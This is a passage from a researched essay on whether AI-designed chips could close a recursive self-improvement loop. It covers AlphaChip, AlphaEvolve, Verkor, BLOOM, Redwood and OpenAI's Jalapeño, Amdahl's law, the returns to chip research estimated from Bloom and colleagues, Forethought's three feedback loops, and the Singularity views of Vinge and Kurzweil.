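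Google DeepMind said in 2024 that its engineers had used the method, by then named AlphaChip, for three generations of TPU, though it has given little detail since, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. By Google's own figures, AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of the Trillium TPU, with wires about 6% shorter than in the engineers' layouts. Repeated use in real products is good evidence that Google's engineers find the method helpful, but it doesn't show whether another tool would have worked as well, which is mostly what the critics asked. AlphaChip speeds up only part of one stage of chip design, and people still design the architecture and write the logic code.

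### AlphaEvolve's changes to chips and training code

*AlphaEvolve* (Alexander Novikov, Ngân Vũ, Marvin Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's next system, which works on code. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic test to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

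AlphaEvolve rewrote the code for an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU to remove unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked the change, and Google put it into an upcoming chip. However, according to the AlphaEvolve paper, the layout software had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

The gains in software were larger. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces, which made that step 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Tuning such code had taken engineers months, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. Gemini also powers AlphaEvolve, so this is a measured case of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors. A 1% reduction would save slightly less than a day in a three-month training run. AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning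 jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

### Processors designed by AI agents

By 2026, agents built on language models were attempting to design whole processors. The start-up Verkor gave its agent a 219-word description of a simple processor, and twelve hours later the agent had produced a layout ready for a factory. Krishna and colleagues, who run the company, compare the processor, VerCore, to a 2011 Intel Celeron, a low-end laptop chip. VerCore's clock runs at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz they had asked for.

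These figures come from simulation. Nobody has manufactured VerCore, as Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, and the layout follows an academic model of a manufacturing process instead of a real factory's rules. Verkor ran the tests itself, using a public simulator to check that the processor gave correct results, and promised to release the files. According to its report, the agent sometimes read circuit code as though the lines ran one after another, like software, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines would make a faster circuit. The agent also needed a very exact brief, and sometimes delivered a much slower processor when the brief left out a target for the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects must still guide such systems.

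A group at Berkeley gave its agents the harder task of improving a processor that people had already refined for more than a decade. *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) started from BOOM, an open-source design whose earlier versions were comparable to low-end phone processors. The agents read detailed records of how programs moved through the chip, proposed changes, wrote the code and tested it. In one case, an agent noticed that memory requests were queuing although the memory had spare capacity. It found that different parts of the chip were labelling their requests with the same number, which made the memory serve them one by one. Fixing the labels cut the time spent waiting on such requests by 7% to 32%, depending on the program.

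In less than a month, the agents made BOOM 2.34 times faster on a standard set of programs. The new design completes 85% more instructions per clock cycle, and its clock runs 27% faster. The clock gain depends on the manufacturing process. The agents could see only the rules of an old, openly published process, because factories keep the rules of modern ones confidential. When the researchers tried the finished design on a commercial process, its slowest chain of logic was about 14% longer than in the original BOOM. Its clock would therefore have to run more slowly than the original's, reducing the overall speedup to roughly 1.6 times.

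The researchers ran the full tests on reprogrammable chips that imitate the processor exactly, in an environment the agents could not alter, but no factory has made the processor itself. People spent many months building the system, chose the test programs and helped with a few difficult bugs. The agents' target was at first instructions per cycle, which they raised with changes that made the clock up to 2.5 times slower, wiping out the gain. When progress slowed, people told them to aim for total speed instead.

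Other projects that used agents to build processors divided the work in much the same way. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested the code, while a person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a rare case in which the design went to a factory. One person, working evenings and weekends, directed a fleet of agents and reached tape-out in five weeks, on a manufacturing run that many small projects share. The design was small, and tape-out shows only that the layout went to the factory.

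### Redwood, the August 2026 claim by Architect Labs

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, made a larger claim in August 2026. According to the abstract of *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a specification for a chip that runs AI models in devices such as robots, and the company's AI system produced everything else in under two weeks, including the logic code, tests and software. When the architects changed the specification, a new version was running within 48 hours.

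Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rewire by loading a new design. It has not been manufactured as a dedicated chip. The company compares it with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. On one small language model, the FPGA version produced 12.1 tokens (pieces of text) per second and the Jetson produced 28, according to iXBT's *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026). The company projects that a manufactured Redwood would produce 49 tokens per second using about half the Jetson's power.

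The projection is more modest than it looks, because 49 is roughly what the same design would produce at 1 GHz. The FPGA runs at 250 MHz and the Jetson at 1,020 MHz, so Redwood already does about 1.75 times as much per clock cycle as the Jetson. Whether a manufactured Redwood can run at the projected speed and power remains unproven, and the Berkeley design shows how much such an estimate can change with the manufacturing process. All the performance figures come from Architect Labs. Nvidia plans to release a successor to the Jetson in the first half of 2027, with twice the performance of the current model (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*).

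### Jalapeño, OpenAI's manufactured chip

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for inference (running finished AI models for users), is the strongest case because it has been manufactured. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that OpenAI's models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". Ho puts the usual time at 18 months to two years in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. He also says that AI made his engineers much more productive but did not replace them.

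In August OpenAI published measurements comparing Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at its peak on three public models and answered requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. The Nvidia chips ran without one of their advantages, a technique for producing several tokens at once. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that with this technique switched on for Nvidia, Jalapeño's lead in speed on one of the models fell from 3.6 to 2.2 times.

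Analysts from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) confirm those runs but say that OpenAI supplied all the numbers and that they did not run the full set of tests. They consider Rubin, Nvidia's newer generation, a fairer comparison than Blackwell. Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results, and about the same per dollar. But Rubin systems were already shipping to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples.

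AI accounts for a small part of that performance. OpenAI told the Hot Chips conference in August that AI-assisted design had shrunk the chip's matrix unit by 10% and its vector unit by 8%. In a later post, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI raised the vector unit figure to about 13% and said the changes worked in the finished chips. Reductions of that size in two units can't explain a lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times. Shan and colleagues mainly credit the joint design of hardware and software, along with a strong team and a lot of money. OpenAI has not said AI invented the architecture.

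AI's contribution to the nine-month timeline is harder to judge, because nobody designed the same chip without AI and Broadcom brought long experience of turning designs into silicon. OpenAI's work for AMD, another chip company, allows a clearer comparison, since AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised the designs. OpenAI reports improving the combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% on AMD's main graphics processor, and describes this as about a year's progress in under five months. AMD has sent some of these changes to be manufactured.

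### How much faster design shortens a full round

If design takes 18 months of a 30-month round and AI doubles its speed, the round falls to 21 months. Making design ten times faster cuts it to 1.8 months and the round to 13.8, which makes the round 2.2 times faster. Making design a hundred times faster cuts the round only to 12.2 months. The speedup can never exceed 2.5 times because the other 12 months stay the same. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the round that becomes faster and s is how many times faster it becomes, the whole round speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s).

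Published estimates of design time vary with the starting point. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual path from concept to tape-out at two to three years. Krishna and colleagues estimate 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip and expect AI to cut that to three to six months, about a sixth of the time. In the 30-month example, designing six times faster would halve the length of the round.

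For Jalapeño, the reported dates are complete enough to reconstruct a whole round, ending with the first planned deployment:

| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring to first logic code | mid-2024 to early 2025 | 7 |
| First logic code to tape-out | early 2025 to November 2025 | 9 |
| Tape-out to first chips in the laboratory | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 |
| First chips to first deployment | May 2026 to end of 2026 | 7 |
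| Whole round | | 29 |

The dates are approximate. ServeTheHome's summary of OpenAI's own timeline has software running on the chip in early 2026. That would shorten the third step and lengthen the fourth without changing the total.

The nine months are therefore less than a third of the 29-month round. Had that step taken Ho's usual 18 to 24 months, the round would have lasted 38 to 44 months. Even if AI accounts for all the time saved, it made the whole round only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster. Making the same step another ten times faster would shorten the round to about 21 months. If everything before tape-out took no time, 13 months would remain. These figures count only the time to first deployment, which comes early in the chip's production, since Shan and colleagues expect most of it towards the end of 2027.

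Companies can release chips more often than once per round by overlapping the rounds, as OpenAI does. In August 2026 it described its second generation as "deep in development", with a third taking shape. This brings products out sooner but doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because a chip can't help design the next one until it works.

Faster design can also produce better chips instead of earlier ones. Engineers normally fix an architecture years before they know which AI models it will run. *Redwood* argues that they therefore include general-purpose features that may turn out useless. A team that designs quickly can settle the architecture later. OpenAI was still making major changes to Jalapeño on the day it froze the logic code. The Amdahl calculation covers only time, so it omits this benefit.

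### From one chip to its successor

No published measurement shows that a chip designed with AI has sped up the design of its successor.

Jalapeño has not yet had the chance to contribute to chip design. The models that helped design it ran on Nvidia's chips, as Shan and colleagues observe. Its second generation was well advanced while the first existed only as samples. Once OpenAI has enough Jalapeño chips, they could contribute to later generations by running design agents, since OpenAI did not build them for training new models, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out.

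Architect Labs has come closest to closing the loop, on a very small scale. It ran Qwen, an existing language model, on its Redwood chip to look for improvements to the next Redwood. The model found several, and the company calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement. But Redwood did not speed up the design of its successor. The same model would have made the same kind of suggestions on any hardware, and it would have produced them more than twice as fast on the Jetson.

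Google has had more time than anyone else to see whether AI-designed chips speed up the design of their successors. Its TPUs contain layouts by AlphaChip and run models like those behind AlphaEvolve. But the company has published no figures on whether each TPU took less time to design than the one before, or on how much of any time saved was due to the previous chip.

AI has become better at chip design mainly because the models have improved. OpenAI asked successive models to speed up two small open-source processors, and the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. Faster chips would let such models run faster, but much of the design time is spent on other steps. In the Berkeley project, each attempt at a better processor took 41 hours, most of it spent simulating the design and converting it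 into logic gates. Simulation time doubled as the processor grew more complex.

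## Fifty years of chip progress: whether better designers outpace harder designs

A feedback loop in chip design can fail even if AI does all the design work, because each chip may be harder to design than the last. If each new chip runs twice as fast but the next one takes three times as much work to design, machines that design their own chips will take longer each round. The chip industry has kept records of its progress since the early 1970s, and economists have estimated how much research that progress took.

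### The research behind Moore's law

The standard estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). Moore's law, in its original sense, is that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a processor doubles about every two years. The economists found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad later used this finding to argue against the intelligence explosion.

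An earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), describes the data. The economists collected the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. They included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would have understated early research spending. For conglomerates such as Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the spending could have hired, although some of the money paid for equipment and materials.

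By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. The economists assumed that density grew at a steady 35% a year, the continuous rate that doubles a quantity every two years, rather than measuring its growth year by year. They noted that any slowdown would strengthen their conclusion. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18. If it had stayed constant, density would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

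### The same data as returns to research

An 18-fold rise in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. Over 43 years, chip density doubled every two years, or about 21.5 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. This suggests that r, the returns to research, is about 5, and a closed loop accelerates whenever r is above 1.

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Bloom and colleagues asked whether a constant number of researchers could keep density growing at a constant percentage rate. If density is C^r, where C is all the research done so far, its annual percentage growth is r times that year's research divided by C. A constant number of researchers adds the same amount each year to an ever larger C, so percentage growth slows whatever the value of r. Research productivity in the economists' sense would therefore fall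 whether r were 0.5 or 5.

Between 1971 and 2014, each doubling of chip density took about 14% more research effort than the one before. Yudkowsky's halving series and Moravec's first equation both assume that the effort stays constant, but correcting this changes the halving series surprisingly little. Suppose machines take over the research, and doubling the density of their chips doubles their speed. Each doubling then takes 14% more work than the last, but the designers work twice as fast, so it takes them 57% as long. The rounds last 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, and add up to 4.7 years instead of 4. The acceleration would stop only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the one before.

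Even if r was about 5 all along, chip progress would not have exploded decades ago, because the feedback loop was never closed. Denser chips did not produce more researchers or make them think faster. Research grew by 6.8% a year because companies spent more on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI may differ from earlier chip-design tools in how much of the research it could do itself.

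The estimate of r depends on which research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and the last two columns of this table follow from their figures if density doubled 21.5 times:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Doublings of density per doubling of effort | Extra effort for each successive doubling of density |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms, weighted by semiconductors' share of their patents | 8-fold | 7.2 | 10% |
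| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip makers at half weight | 11-fold | 6.2 | 12% |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 | 14% |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip makers at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 | 16% |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 2.5 | 31% |

The Intel row mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up into a giant, since Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, but it still gives an r well above 1. If density had doubled only every three years, r would still be about 3.4 under the main estimate of effort.

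Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, estimated in 2023 that r was about 5.2 for computing power per dollar, based on data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses his figure and gives a range of 4.3 to 7.1.

The r of 5 for chips is unusually high. Research effort in the US economy has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s, according to Bloom and colleagues. If productivity grew by roughly 2% a year over that period, r for the economy as a whole was only about 0.5. The chip figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI could improve medicines or crops.

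### Why an r of 5 may be too high

An AI that replaces human researchers provides thinking, but laboratories also need equipment, materials and test runs. Bloom and colleagues counted spending on all of these. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, assume that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers r from about 5 to about 3. If everything else stays fixed, doubling the thinking then multiplies total research effort by only about 1.5. In the halving series with harder designs, each round would take about 75% as long as the last instead of 57%, and all the rounds together would take about 8 years.

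Even that assumes extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment and experiments. The growth in research spending also excludes most of the cost of building the factories needed to turn the industry's ideas into denser chips.

Research in other fields is another reason for caution, because a discovery in materials science might improve chips without appearing in any chip company's budget. Bloom and colleagues observe that such help makes chip research look more productive than it was, so it cannot explain the decline they found. But their data would then overstate what a loop confined to chip research could achieve. If half the progress in density came from outside the industry, r for the industry's own research would be about half as large.

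Returns measured over decades may not apply to a much faster explosion. Research effort took 43 years to grow 18-fold, which left time to train people, build laboratories and divide up the work. In the halving series, it would grow 16-fold in under four years. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplicated work when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually.

A smaller difficulty is that r is defined using all the research done so far, while the 18-fold rise is in research done per year. The two grow at the same rate if yearly effort has risen at a steady rate for a long time. But if the count starts in 1959, when the integrated circuit was new, and effort rose by 6.8% a year from then on, accumulated research grew about 33-fold between 1971 and 2014, which would make r about 4.3.

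Davidson and colleagues also adjust r upward, because a company that doubles its computing power can train a better AI system as well as run twice as many copies. They estimate that this roughly doubles r, from 3 to 6. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and lower it further, without giving a figure, because some experts think current chip technology is near its limits. They conclude, in what they call a rough research note, that r is still "comfortably above 1".

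The upward adjustment does not apply to a speed explosion, in which machines become faster but not smarter. Without it, their other numbers would lower r from 3 to about 2. That is still enough for acceleration, but with a much smaller margin for error than the original 5.

*GATE*'s equation for hardware progress has one parameter for how strongly research raises the pace of progress, set at 0.4, and another for how much harder progress becomes as hardware improves, set at 0.0769. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 5.2. *GATE* allows the difficulty parameter to be about ten times higher or lower, so with the other parameter unchanged, r could be anywhere from about 0.5 to about 50. Most of that range is above 1, but it includes values below 1, which would mean the loop slows down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses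 the same kind of ratio and traces it to Bloom and colleagues.

### Forethought's three loops

Chip design is only part of what makes AI systems more capable. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves the methods and data used to train AI systems, and the programs that run them.
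- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

They estimate how likely each loop is to accelerate by itself once AI has fully taken over the work. A companion note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimates how far each loop could go. The table combines these estimates with delays that Chan and colleagues describe:

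| Loop | Delay before a gain feeds back | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Almost none for some changes, three months or more for a large training run | About 50% | About 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Usually years of manufacturing | About 65% | About 200-fold with current technology, a few million-fold in all |
| Chip production | Usually years of construction | About 80% | About 300,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

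The percentages are the Forethought researchers' judgement. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles, which would make acceleration less likely. The estimates of the room for growth are based partly on physics and partly on guesswork. For software, the researchers estimated that training a future model, GPT-6, would take about 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They then added a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹² for possible improvements on human learning, and took the middle of the resulting range. The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics.

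Chip production has the highest odds because its r should be at least about 1 almost by definition. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots in the same time, and any improvement in robot design raises r. Scarce raw materials could lower r below 1, although the authors argue that innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. But robots can't yet build chip factories without people, so this loop is also the furthest from existing.

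The loops more likely to accelerate are also slower. Even with a high r, the first doubling may take years if it requires a new factory. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for this reason. A loop with an r only slightly above 1 but a generation time of weeks could overtake a chip loop with an r of 4. Economic research on these loops has also concentrated on software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves separate treatment of software, hardware and data to future work.

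Running several loops at once makes acceleration more likely. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the r values add up. If software and chip technology each had an r of 0.6, neither could accelerate alone, but together they would have an r of 1.2 and could. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% for all three loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* illustrates this reinforcement with a simple simulation, in which automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors led to a finite-time singularity within six years.

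The loops could also fail together, which is why the combined odds are not higher. Both hardware loops become weaker if extra computing power does little to make AI more intelligent, and all three loops do if experiments or other physical steps hold research back so much that extra intelligence does little to speed it up.

### Hawkins's objection and the distance to the ceiling

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and later worked on theories of the brain, raised an objection that does not depend on r. He argued that computers can only become so large and so fast, so machines that improve themselves would reach the same limits human engineers would have reached, only a little sooner, and there would be no Singularity.

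Hawkins is right that there is a ceiling, and Davidson and colleagues agree. They expect any acceleration to be part of an S-curve, which bends upwards and then flattens as r falls below 1. How much his objection matters depends on how far away the ceiling is and how much sooner machines would reach it.

Current chip technology may be fairly close to its limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, that chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching it. That is fewer than eight doublings, or about 15 years of progress at one doubling every two years. In a loop where each round includes six months of fabrication and makes the next design 14% harder, machines would reach the limit in about seven years. This fits Hawkins's description quite well, since progress would reach the limit about eight years sooner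 and then stop.

New kinds of chip could go much further. The best-understood boundary is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. This minimum depends on temperature. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

Davidson and colleagues turn this into a limit on AI chips in three steps:

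1. A basic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it erases at least 8. Allowing for intermediate steps, they round this up to 10.
2. One joule can therefore pay for at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.
3. Current chips manage about 10¹³ operations per joule, so there is room for roughly a three-million-fold improvement.

A three-million-fold improvement is about 21.5 doublings, as many as chips went through under Moore's law between 1971 and 2014. At the same pace, human engineers would need another 43 years to reach the limit. The loop with six months of fabrication would need about 14 years, if every round still doubled efficiency and someone found the necessary technology. That would be about a third of the time, a much larger speedup than Hawkins's "a bit faster" suggests.

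Nobody knows how to build a chip that efficient. It would probably involve new materials or new ways of switching, each of which might take far longer than six months to bring into production. Landauer's limit shows only that physics allows the improvements. It also applies only when a computer discards information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy, but is still far from practical use.

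Hawkins mentioned the size of computers as well as their speed, and size has a much higher limit. Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. They thought this share could rise about a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives their 300,000-fold figure for chip production. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another factor of about a billion. These figures cover only the available energy, not whether anyone would want to build so many chips.

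### Faster chips and more chips

Density, efficiency and the number of chips measure how much computing there is, but not how quickly a computer can finish a single chain of thought in which every step needs the result of the one before. For a long time, the amount of computing and this speed rose together. Intel's first processor, in 1971, ran at 0.74 million clock ticks per second (0.74 MHz), and by 2004 the company was selling one that ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz), a little over twelve doublings in 33 years.

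Then clock speeds almost stopped rising. Engineers had been able to lower the voltage as transistors shrank, so chips could run faster without getting much hotter. By the mid-2000s, they could not lower it much further without the transistors leaking too much current, so engineers used the additional transistors to build more processing units that worked side by side. Bloom and colleagues mention the shift from speed to energy saving only in a footnote, because their measure of progress counts transistors.

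This makes a great difference for a speed explosion. Between 2004 and 2014 research effort roughly doubled, if it followed the industry's average growth rate, while the top clock speed of Intel's desktop processors rose only from 3.8 to about 4.4 GHz. That is about a fifth of a doubling, which would make r for clock speed about 0.2. Processors also came to do more in each clock cycle, so r for the speed of a single task was higher. But doubling the research budget over that decade could not have produced another five doublings of speed.

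The chips that run today's AI systems typically have lower clock speeds than a good desktop processor of 2004, but they do thousands of calculations at once. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, but the chips can divide up the arithmetic within each token. Better memory and wiring can therefore still make a single model run faster, as they did in OpenAI's Jalapeño, which answered requests faster than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Spreading the work over more chips also helps, until they spend too much time waiting for one another, partly because even light travels only 6 centimetres in one clock cycle at 5 GHz.

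Additional chips can more easily run more copies of a model than make each copy faster, and running more copies is like hiring more engineers of the same speed. Suppose a design takes one engineer a year, and half of the work must be done in sequence. A thousand engineers would still need about six months, while one engineer who thought a thousand times faster would finish in about nine hours. Copies may also duplicate each other's work.

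The parameters in *GATE* give a rough estimate of the slowdown. *GATE* raises research input to the power of 0.4, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 32%. If the first round takes two years and each round doubles the number of AI researchers, every later round takes about 80% as long as the one before. The total is about 10 years, compared with 4 in the halving series. Growth still accelerates, because the difficulty of each doubling rises by only about 5%.

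The stall in clock speeds is therefore a strong objection to Yudkowsky's series, in which every machine thinks twice as fast as its predecessor. It is a much weaker objection to Solomonoff's model, which requires only cheaper machines and more of them.

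## Vinge and Kurzweil: a Singularity caused by superintelligence and one read off a trend

The chip industry's record is evidence about how fast a feedback loop could run. The Singularity is a larger prediction, and its two best-known advocates base it on different grounds. Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to cause it, while Ray Kurzweil expects it because technology has been accelerating for a very long time. Strong evidence against one of these predictions can therefore have almost no effect on the other.

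### Vinge's essay of 1993

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He named four ways this could happen. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, as could large networks together with their users. People could become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

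His argument then takes three steps:

1. When a greater intelligence drives progress, progress becomes much faster.
2. That progress includes the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale.
3. People can then no longer predict the future with the models they have used so far.

Vinge supported the first step with an analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because changes have to be tried out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals. He gave less support for the second step, Good's repetition of the loop, writing only that there "seems no reason why" it would not happen.

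The third step gives the Singularity its name. Vinge first noticed the problem among science fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would only get more technical riches than they could absorb.

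Vinge meant more by superintelligence than greater speed. He called a human-like mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. A speed explosion would therefore produce only the weaker kind of superintelligence, and Vinge thought the best guesses about life after the Singularity would come from thinking about the stronger kind.

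Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If the brain were far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware improvements would level off because nobody could automate the design work that further improvements required. He thought the strongest argument against him was that people might never manage to write the software. He expressed this as a half-joking law that software's maximum ability rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware's power would then add the same amount of ability.

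Even under this law, the loop could accelerate for a while. Suppose each doubling of chip performance adds as much design ability as the human designers had at the start, and makes the next doubling 14% harder, as it has in the chip industry. The first doubling takes two years and the eighth takes seven and a half months. After that, difficulty grows faster than design ability, so the doublings slow down, and the 26th takes two years again.

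### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil extrapolates from past technological progress. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, each technology improves quickly and then approaches a limit, which pushes people to find a replacement. He therefore expects the overall trend to continue after any one technology stops improving, and his equations give exponential or double exponential growth.

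The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Kurzweil's best-known estimate, that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when the century began. A rate that doubles every decade gives roughly that number. The first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century.

Half of that total falls in the 2090s, and only about 2% comes before 2045, when Kurzweil predicts the Singularity will occur. An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so nothing in the curve marks 2045 as special, and critics have accused Kurzweil of seeing a "knee" that cannot exist. He needs something outside the curve to fix the date, so he compares machines with people. He expects machine intelligence to greatly exceed the combined power of all human brains by 2045.

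Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029, sixteen years before his Singularity. In the slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) listed him under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. A "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. Vinge considered both possible and found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff.

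### Three schools and where they conflict

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mixing several theories into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- Accelerating change, the school of Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up. The strong claim is that it follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions, including AI.
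- The event horizon, the school of Vinge. The core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future far stranger than new gadgets could. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as it is.
- The intelligence explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. The core claim is that smarter minds can improve intelligence further. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process produces superintelligence.

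The average must be more than one for the same reason as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. If it is 0.9, a chain dies out after about ten improvements.

The schools' core claims support each other, but their strong claims conflict. Extending today's Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the other two schools. The event horizon school holds that no such forecast is possible, and the explosion school holds that progress will by then be much faster than the old curve. These two schools also conflict with each other, because the explosion school predicts what superhuman minds will do.

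Vinge quoted Good's argument at length and called the Singularity an "intellectual runaway", so he held a version of the intelligence explosion view as well as the event horizon view.

### Superintelligence as cause and as result

In Good's and Vinge's predictions, superintelligence causes the break in history because of what a greater mind can do. Kurzweil defines his Singularity by superintelligence, but he sees superintelligence as one result of a trend that began long before computers, and he infers it from that trend.

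This is why both sides of the debate keep returning to superintelligence. Showing that it is impossible would remove the cause in Vinge's account and refute Kurzweil's conclusion. If critics showed instead that the trend is ending, Kurzweil would lose his reason for expecting a Singularity, but Vinge's Singularity would only be delayed. Vinge used the hardware trend to estimate when the first superhuman mind would appear, and his argument doesn't depend on the trend after that.

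| Criticism | Effect on Good and Vinge | Effect on Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman machines are impossible | Removes the cause, unless improved humans take their place | Refutes the conclusion, though computing may keep improving |
| The trend in computing is ending | Delays the first superhuman machine | Removes the main reason for the prediction |
| Software and brain science lag behind hardware | May prevent the first superhuman machine | Makes the dates too early, or breaks the trend |
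| Each smarter designer achieves less than the last | Stops the runaway | Little effect while the overall trend continues |
| Nobody can predict a superhuman mind | Threatens the step from one machine to the next | Threatens every forecast beyond human-level AI |

Readers who know only one version can easily reject both. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* describes an example. The reviewer first read about the idea in an article full of quotations from Kurzweil and exponential graphs, and dismissed it despite believing that people could build AI and that it would have profound effects.

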